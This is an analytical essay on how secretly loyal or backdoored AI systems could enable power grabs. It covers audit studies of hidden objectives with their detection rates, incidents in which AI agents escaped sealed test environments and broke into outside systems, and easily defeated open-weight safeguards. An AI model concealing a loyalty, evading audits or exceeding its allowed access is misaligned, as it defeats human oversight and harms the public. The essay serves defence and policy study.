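An AI system with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one actor, can do its job well for years before that actor gives an order. Cruder attacks that sabotage an AI system's abilities are easier to find because, as *AI Integrity* (2026) explains, they tend to show up in ordinary performance tests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that regulation, customers and public scrutiny may deal with a loyalty that a company has written into its model spec, but that a hidden one is designed to escape them. The paper mentions a model already in use that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

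AI systems that are secretly loyal to a plotter make a power grab harder both to prevent and to reverse. An army that believes its robots will refuse unlawful orders may drop its other safeguards. After a seizure, legislators in hiding may ask their own AI system whether power engineers are ready to go on strike. If the system secretly serves the new ruler, it can advise them to wait and omit a general's offer of help from its summary of their messages. Forethought warns that secretly loyal systems could give a plotter's opponents bad technical and strategic advice. Opponents who suspect this must either do without AI or rely on a system that may be working against them.

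Forethought thinks it would be very difficult today to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because people would have to do a lot of technical work. *AI Integrity* also considers such attacks unlikely at current levels of capability. The need for human work will give less protection as AI takes over the research.

A more lasting weakness of secret loyalties is that each must serve someone, and few people could use a secretly loyal army. Auditors can therefore start with a short list of suspects, such as the developer's executives, the head of state and a few foreign governments.

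### What audits for hidden objectives have found

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a game that later researchers have built on. One group trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

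A game with one model and four teams can't give a reliable success rate, and people can't play again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator. They built 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a model in four ways. The behaviours ranged from flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The investigator questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

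Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditor knew about the loyalty to a politician that they had planted. The table gives their results alongside those of *AuditBench*.

| Study | What the auditor had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Ordinary conversation with the model | 35.5% of runs succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | A second AI that generated many varied prompts | 58% with the best such tool |
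| Lamerton and Roger | Prepared prompts, without knowing whom the model served | No detections |
| Lamerton and Roger | Prepared prompts, knowing whom it served | At most 17% of attempts with any method |
| Lamerton and Roger | 100 training conversations, about one in eight of them planted | Five of the seven most suspicious were planted |

The 58% is generous, since the investigator had ten guesses. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. Tools that read a model's internal workings helped with the easiest group but made results slightly worse on the hardest. Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but misread it. In one case, it received a description of a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation and wrongly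 concluded that the model was flattering its user.

Access to training data looks especially valuable. The successful teams in the Marks study had it, the investigator in *AuditBench* did not, and Lamerton and Roger got their best results with it. But Lamerton and Roger's samples were very small. When only about one training conversation in 32 was planted, the monitor gave its highest rating to three conversations, one of which was planted. They also warn that a more sophisticated attacker might defeat this kind of check.

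Working through a list of suspects is slow, because an auditor must also guess the circumstances in which the loyalty would show. With 20 suspects, 50 circumstances and 20 test conversations for each combination, an audit would need 20,000 conversations. That may be practical for an army buying robots, but not for every update to every model.

Nobody has tested these methods on a loyalty that a capable company was really trying to hide. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models had narrow extra training, which may make them easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour developed more diffusely. But a real auditor could spend far more time and money than their investigator did.

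Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as open questions whether tools that examine a model's internals can detect a secret loyalty and whether anyone can remove one. Removal matters more for reversing a power grab than for preventing one. An army that finds a secret loyalty in a model before buying it can reject the model, but legislators in hiding after a power grab may have no other model to use.

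### How long companies took to notice and to disclose incidents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give rough evidence about how long detection can take. In these incidents, AI agents did things their developers had not intended, but nobody was trying to take over a state.

In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to the Australian government. OpenAI learned of this about two months later, in August, and told the government in September. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems, in incidents dating back to April. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the models had reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. Anthropic's disclosure came up to about three months after the incidents, but the dates don't show how long Anthropic took to notice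 them.

Delays in noticing a power grab and delays in disclosing it need different remedies. Better monitoring helps a company notice sooner, but legislators, courts and foreign governments can act only after the company discloses what it found. If the company's own chief executive were planning the power grab, he might withhold everything the monitoring found.

Three months is a long time compared with some of the reversal windows discussed earlier. If a ruler needs six months to replace his engineers, opponents who learn of the power grab three months late have lost half their time to respond. If AI capability doubles every month, they are also behind by a factor of eight.

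Detection can be much faster when there is a victim. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Someone who plants a secret loyalty or builds up a robot force doesn't break into anyone's computers, so there may be no victim to raise the alarm.

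A plotter would also try to conceal his actions, so deliberate preparation could stay hidden for longer than these accidents did. And the known cases include only those that somebody eventually found. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

### Whistleblowers and usage logs

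An employee who reports that an executive has asked for an unmonitored copy of a model can help stop a power grab. After a power grab, a technician can tell strikers how long the ruler's robots will keep working without repairs. Protecting such people therefore helps with both prevention and reversal.

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how fear can keep employees quiet. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that the company fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Even if OpenAI was right to fire the three, people who fear losing their jobs will report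 less.

A law could reduce this fear without letting employees publish trade secrets. It could make it legal to give confidential information to several named recipients, such as a regulator and legislators from more than one party, so that no single recipient could suppress a report. But whistleblowing works only while people do the sensitive work, and once AI systems train their own successors, there may be no person involved who could object.

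Logs of how people use AI can reveal misuse even when no employee dares to report it. Forethought recommends reviewing patterns of use together with each user's role and duties, because a request that is normal for a security engineer may be suspicious from a chief executive. If the company copies each log entry to an outside archive as it is made, an executive can't quietly erase the record later. The archive's staff would also notice if entries stopped arriving. After a seizure of power, investigators could use the logs to work out which models someone had tampered with and which older versions were probably safe.

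A ruler could use the same archive to find out what his opponents had asked their AI systems. The archive should therefore record changes to models and what people with special access do, but not the public's conversations. Keeping it in an allied country would make it harder for him to reach.

### Embedded evaluators

*Embedded evaluators* are outside researchers who work inside an AI company. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Tests of a finished model might also come too late to catch a secret loyalty that one generation of AI systems has passed to the next.

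Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public.

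METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) already contains such redactions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the redactions leave legislators trusting METR's judgement without being able to check it.

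OpenAI has given evaluators less access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months there, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but thinks the programme falls short of the employee-level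 access that chief executive Sam Altman promised.

Most of this work concerns misbehaving AI rather than executives planning a power grab. Apollo comes closest to looking for loyalties that one model passes on to the next, because it will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on their successors. To detect a power grab, evaluators would also need to see who has unrestricted access to the best models and what those people do with it.

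The evaluators would also need to be independent. Reuters notes that the companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluations and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

Embedded evaluators can also help reverse a power grab, since they would know how the systems work and could advise a legislature in exile. An executive could expel them on the day of a seizure, but their contracts could require them to announce an expulsion at once, which would alert outsiders. This arrangement doesn't cover a head of government who misuses robots that the army already owns, so a country would also need similar evaluators inside its defence ministry, reporting to the legislature.

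### The cost of false alarms

An audit that finds every hidden loyalty is of little use if it also reports loyalties that do not exist. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an AI auditor on an unmodified model. In only 8% to 53% of trials, depending on the prompt, the auditor correctly concluded that the model had no hidden trait. Many of the false findings were vague, such as a goal of keeping users engaged. Models can also give false confessions. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an unmodified model did so on four of 22 audit questions, and its false claims included having a hidden objective.

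False alarms can outnumber real ones even when an audit is much better than this. Suppose ten of 10,000 models have a secret loyalty, and an audit catches six of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That is about 500 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 85 is real. A second check that kept 90% of the real alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones would leave about five real alarms and five false ones. This result requires the two checks to make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both rely on the same AI auditor.

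The more harm a response does, the surer people need to be that a plot is real. Suppose averting a seizure would prevent 1,000 units of harm, while pausing one model would do one unit of harm and a general strike would do 100. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance of a real plot is above 0.1%, and the strike if it is above 10%. A single alarm from this audit would justify the pause but not the strike.

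False alarms also make people less willing to respond to later ones. If two mistaken calls to strike reduced the earlier example's 20,000 strikers to 5,000, a ruler who detains 200 a day could end the next strike in 25 days instead of 100. A leader could also use a false alarm about disloyal machines to justify emergency powers, so the person who raises an alarm should not be the one who gains power from it.

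### When detection would be good enough to rely on

The most useful evidence would come from blind trials on models as capable as those that armies and ministries use. An independent group would plant loyalties in some of the models without telling the auditors how many. The auditors should have only the access that companies normally give them. They should also have weaker AI than the group that planted the loyalties, because Forethought expects a leading company to have better AI than its auditors.

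Many such trials are needed. If auditors find every planted loyalty in 30 independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that their miss rate is below 10%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. The auditors would also have to clear nearly all the models with no planted loyalty. Results so far fall well short of either standard.

Audits cannot find a plot that doesn't depend on a secret loyalty, so companies and ministries should also hold unannounced drills. An authorised team could imitate an early step, such as an executive's request to switch off logging, and measure how long it takes for someone inside to notice and someone outside to find out. To prevent a seizure, the total should be shorter than the time a plotter needs to finish preparing, and to reverse one, it should leave opponents enough time to organise while reversal is still possible. A drill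 that only the company's own staff noticed would count as a failure, because a chief executive planning a seizure could order them to keep quiet.

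## How the number of actors changes the answer

Outsiders who learn of a power grab will probably need good AI of their own to resist a ruler who has advanced AI. That is a reason to want many companies, governments and institutions to have the best systems, but anyone who has them could also use them to seize power.

### Usurpers, resisters and helpers

People who argue about how many actors should have advanced AI often conflate three numbers. These are the number of *potential usurpers*, who could try to seize power; the number of *potential resisters*, who could oppose an attempt; and the number of *needed helpers*, whose cooperation a usurper needs, such as soldiers, power engineers or the only maker of a particular part.

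Giving another company frontier AI usually adds both a potential usurper and a potential resister, because the two roles require much the same abilities. For example, an AI system that could find a flaw in a usurper's drones after a coup could also have helped someone stage the coup by finding a flaw in the army's drones.

The number of helpers a usurper needs can change even if the number of companies with advanced AI stays the same. Suppose a usurper depends on ten groups of helpers, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. All ten will cooperate only 35% of the time. If machines replace seven of the groups, the remaining three will all cooperate 73% of the time, so automation helps the usurper.

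Each AI company can also have less leverage when there are more of them. A ruler who wants AI for his ministries needs only one willing supplier. If each company independently has a 50% chance of refusing him, his chance of finding a supplier rises from 50% with one company to about 88% with three.

### An illustration with three actors and with twenty

To take invented numbers, suppose that over some period each actor has a 2% chance of trying to seize power, and every attempt succeeds at first. Each of the other actors then has a 30% chance of resisting, and all of them decide independently.

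| | 3 actors | 20 actors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one attempt | 6% | 33% |
| Chance of reversal if one resister is enough | 51% | Over 99% |
| Chance of reversal if more than half must resist | 9% | 3% |
| Chance of a lasting seizure if one resister is enough | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| Chance of a lasting seizure if more than half must resist | 5% | 32% |

An attempt is more than five times as likely with 20 actors as with three. If one resister is enough, the higher chance of an attempt hardly matters, because the chance that all 19 others stand aside is 0.7¹⁹, or about one in 900. But if more than half must resist, at least ten of the 19 are needed, and on average fewer than six will resist.

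More actors therefore help if only a few need to act. If any three resisters are enough, 19 potential resisters will reverse a seizure 95% of the time. More actors can also help if they coordinate. If the 19 agree to act together on a public signal, and the agreement holds half the time, they will reverse half of all seizures instead of 3%.

Moving from one actor to a few may not reduce the risk. On these numbers, a sole holder of advanced AI has a 2% chance of making a lasting seizure of power. With three actors, the total risk is 2.9%, even if one resister is enough to prevent a lasting seizure, and it doesn't fall back to 2% until there are six. But this comparison assumes that a sole holder is no more likely to try than each of several actors. If having no rivals made a sole holder 5% likely to try, three actors would be safer than one.

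The independence assumption matters even more. If all 20 actors rent computers from the same company, a ruler who controls that company can cut them all off. If there is a one in five chance that the ruler controls it, the chance of reversal cannot rise above 80%, however many actors rent from it.

Having more actors also makes prevention harder. With 20 actors instead of three, safeguards would have to cut each actor's chance of attempting a power grab from 2% to about 0.3% to keep the overall chance of an attempt at 6%. Outside evaluators would also have to work inside 20 organisations.

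### How concentrated frontier AI was in late 2026

Only a few companies compete for first place. Epoch AI counted 17 models that led its Capabilities Index between February 2024 and June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, whereas GPT-4 had led for almost a year. But a company can keep the lead when the top model changes. OpenAI led for more than six months, from September 2024 to March 2025, first with o1-mini and then with o1. Some changes at the top also reflect differences too small to be statistically significant.

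Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard of GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark. It expected the number of frontier developers to shrink, partly because of cost, and cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A developer with a long lead could extend it by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them.

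Far more people can use *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or by eight points on its index. The lag is six months on a stricter test, which counts an open-weight model as having caught up only when its estimated score is higher than the closed model's. Between 2023 and October 2025, the average lag was three months.

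The true gap is probably wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Closed developers also leave some of their strongest models unreleased, and the index can include only models with enough public results.

Hacking ability matters especially here, because it could let a small group take over an army's machines or help its opponents disable them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The four-month figure came from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure came from simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which had 32 steps and would take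 a human expert about 20 hours. In 2025 the gap had mostly been six to ten months.

That narrowing may not have continued. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jumps two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. The Decoder later reported that British and American government testers found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but well behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

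Access to the strongest closed models has narrowed at times. Anthropic let selected partners use Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release. Leicht writes that Anthropic negotiated at length before releasing a later model, Fable 5, and had to show American officials how its filters blocked dangerous requests. He says no law gave the officials this authority, and that the developers went along partly because they feared something worse.

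The world therefore has three capable actors or several dozen, depending on how far an actor can lag behind the leaders and still resist. A lag of six months might still allow useful resistance if AI progress is slow, but probably not in a fast takeoff. Because all three leading companies are American, a head of government who could give orders to all of them would face far fewer than three independent resisters at home.

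### The case for plural AI

Some people would deliberately increase the number of actors. In *Plural AI*, Naam (2026) argues for spreading AI capabilities as widely as possible because he considers concentrated power the greatest risk. Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and grew up in the United States hearing his family's stories about it.

Naam puts AI in the same category as the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils and called for full control of the presses. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear for the Church, but not for the world. Luther later used the press to spread his theses across Germany.

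Naam also thinks wide access favours defence. People who run websites, hospitals or power stations need good AI to find weaknesses in their own systems, and he doesn't want them to depend on one central protector. He expects attacks on software to get worse in the near future because attackers adapt quickly, but believes defenders will have the advantage in the long run. He points out that many current attackers use closed commercial models and have got round the safeguards, so keeping models closed does not stop attackers from using them.

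He thinks competition among several closed developers is much safer than a single developer, and that open-weight models add further protection. He would like developers to use one another's AI systems to check their own. This could help against secret loyalties, since a rival's system is less likely to be loyal to the same person.

Naam and Forethought disagree about how the AI market will develop. Naam argues that customers can switch between language models very easily, so no company can lock them in as the maker of an operating system can. Forethought thinks frontier AI has many features of a natural monopoly, because a model costs a great deal to develop and very little to supply to one more customer. The leading company has changed often, which supports Naam, but only a few companies have ever led, which supports Forethought. Both could be right if competition stays fierce among a few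 very rich companies.

AISI notes that the provider of an open-weight model cannot change or withdraw it once people are using it. This is the model's most useful property for reversing a power grab. A usurper who had closed a legislature's account with an AI company could not delete a model that thousands of people had already stored. They would still need chips to run it, and he might seize the large data centres.

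### Why wide access also arms attackers

The same permanence makes open-weight models dangerous. AISI says that releasing a model with dangerous capabilities this way creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse, because anyone can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor it. AISI also found DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards easy to defeat, since the model refused hacking tasks only occasionally and testers could get past a refusal by asking again.

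Such attacks can be cheap. In October, Epoch reported using GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim.

Taking over a state requires much more than the ability to break into browsers. A criminal group with an open-weight model can steal data or shut down a hospital, but it has no robots to hold a capital and no recognized authority. Wide access to such models probably adds many more people who can do serious damage than people who can seize power.

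That damage could still help a usurper. Leicht thinks that reckless or malicious people will eventually get highly capable models, and that governments will not tolerate the results. A wave of attacks would give a head of government a respectable reason to restrict AI to a few trusted partners, and perhaps to claim emergency powers. Spreading AI too freely could then lead to the concentration that Naam fears.

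Naam says he would reconsider if he believed that a single AI model could pose a material risk of human extinction. A model could fall far short of that threshold and still help someone take over a country, so in a dispute about power grabs, the case for plural AI depends on whether wider access creates more effective resisters than usurpers.

### Sharing with some but not everyone

Forethought sees danger in both universal and exclusive access to the AI capabilities that help with seizing power. It argues that if everyone had these capabilities, different actors could keep one another in check, and that exclusive access removes this protection. But it would not release them all, and it would let defenders have hacking tools first.

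Giving defenders early access to Mythos Preview seems to have worked. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before the model's release. Epoch treats this as a sign that AI is finding flaws on a large scale, though the total doesn't show how many Mythos Preview found.

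But a head start for defenders also helps any of them who want power. AISI values the four-to-seven-month lag of open-weight models because it gives defenders time to prepare. During those months, a plotter inside a leading company or government agency has tools that most potential resisters lack.

A country can reduce this danger by choosing the extra holders carefully. In the three-actor illustration where one resister is enough, giving access to two more actors of the same kind lowers the chance of a lasting seizure from 2.9% to 2.4%. If the two are instead a legislative committee and a court, each with a 0.2% chance of trying to seize power and a 60% chance of resisting effectively, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

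The numbers are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a difference of this kind. A legislative committee has many members from rival parties and no troops, so it would struggle to organise a seizure of power. It could still expose a ruler's false claims or direct officials who wanted to resist, but this would work only if other people were willing to act on what the committee said.

Leicht accepts that governments will take more control of frontier AI, but he would divide authority over AI security between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside bodies. Like the balance of power that Ball favours, this division gives each body a reason to notice when another takes too much control.

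### Foreign states as resisters

Foreign governments may have better AI than someone who seizes power in a country with ordinary systems, but they will all be behind someone who takes over the leading country. Using data through the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

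Seven months may not matter much for some kinds of resistance. A foreign government can shelter legislators, recognise them as the lawful authority and store their records without having the best AI. A nuclear-armed state might also deter the new ruler from attacking it, at least until he finds a way to disarm it. Deterrence could keep a national dictatorship from becoming a global one, though it would not restore the legislature. The lasting loss would be smaller, and the regime would still have rivals who might one day help bring it down.

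An embargo could do more, because the ruler would need help from some foreign companies. If only one country makes an essential kind of chipmaking equipment, as the Netherlands does through ASML, that country could slow the ruler's production of new AI chips by refusing to sell it. For goods that many countries sell, nearly all of them would have to refuse, and each would profit from breaking the embargo. The ruler could also stockpile supplies before seizing power or threaten a government that refused to sell. Even a successful embargo would not stop his existing chips from working.

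Foreign governments may not want to help either. Some would accept a dictator who offered them good terms, and a rival might welcome the disorder. Citizens who opposed the ruler might also turn against a resistance that a hostile power supported. Allies could make help more likely by agreeing to stop exports of a few essential parts if a ruler closed the legislature by force. However, a false alarm could then start a trade war between them.

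An American opposition might also depend on foreign AI without asking any government for help. The strongest open-weight models in AISI's and Epoch's tests came from Chinese companies. If American companies obeyed the usurper, the opposition might have to plan with a Chinese model, which it would first need to check for secret loyalties.

### What evidence would settle the matter

The most useful thing to learn is how many resisters it takes to reverse a seizure of power. Companies, ministries and allied governments could learn something about this from exercises. One team would play a usurper who already held the capital, and the others would withdraw cooperation one at a time until he could no longer pay his staff, repair his robots or update their software. The organisers should also test what happens when he cuts off several resisters at once through a supplier they share.

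Governments also need to know how far a company's best internal AI is ahead of the best AI that outsiders can use. Public benchmarks don't cover models that a company keeps to itself. Embedded evaluators could report how many months ahead the company is without revealing how it achieved that lead.

Evidence on attack and defence would help people decide how widely to release particular capabilities. After each major open-weight release, researchers could compare the number of serious flaws that defenders fixed in time with the number that attackers exploited first. If defenders stayed ahead for several releases, Naam's case would be stronger, at least for software.

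Exercises could test how many institutions must refuse to cooperate to defeat a power grab, though nobody can measure the chance that an executive or a president will attempt one. If two or three independent refusals repeatedly proved enough, there would be a good case for giving more institutions access to the best AI and relying more on reversal. If most of the institutions with access had to act together, each new one would add to the danger until they had a tested way to coordinate, and a country would do better to keep their number small and watch them closely.
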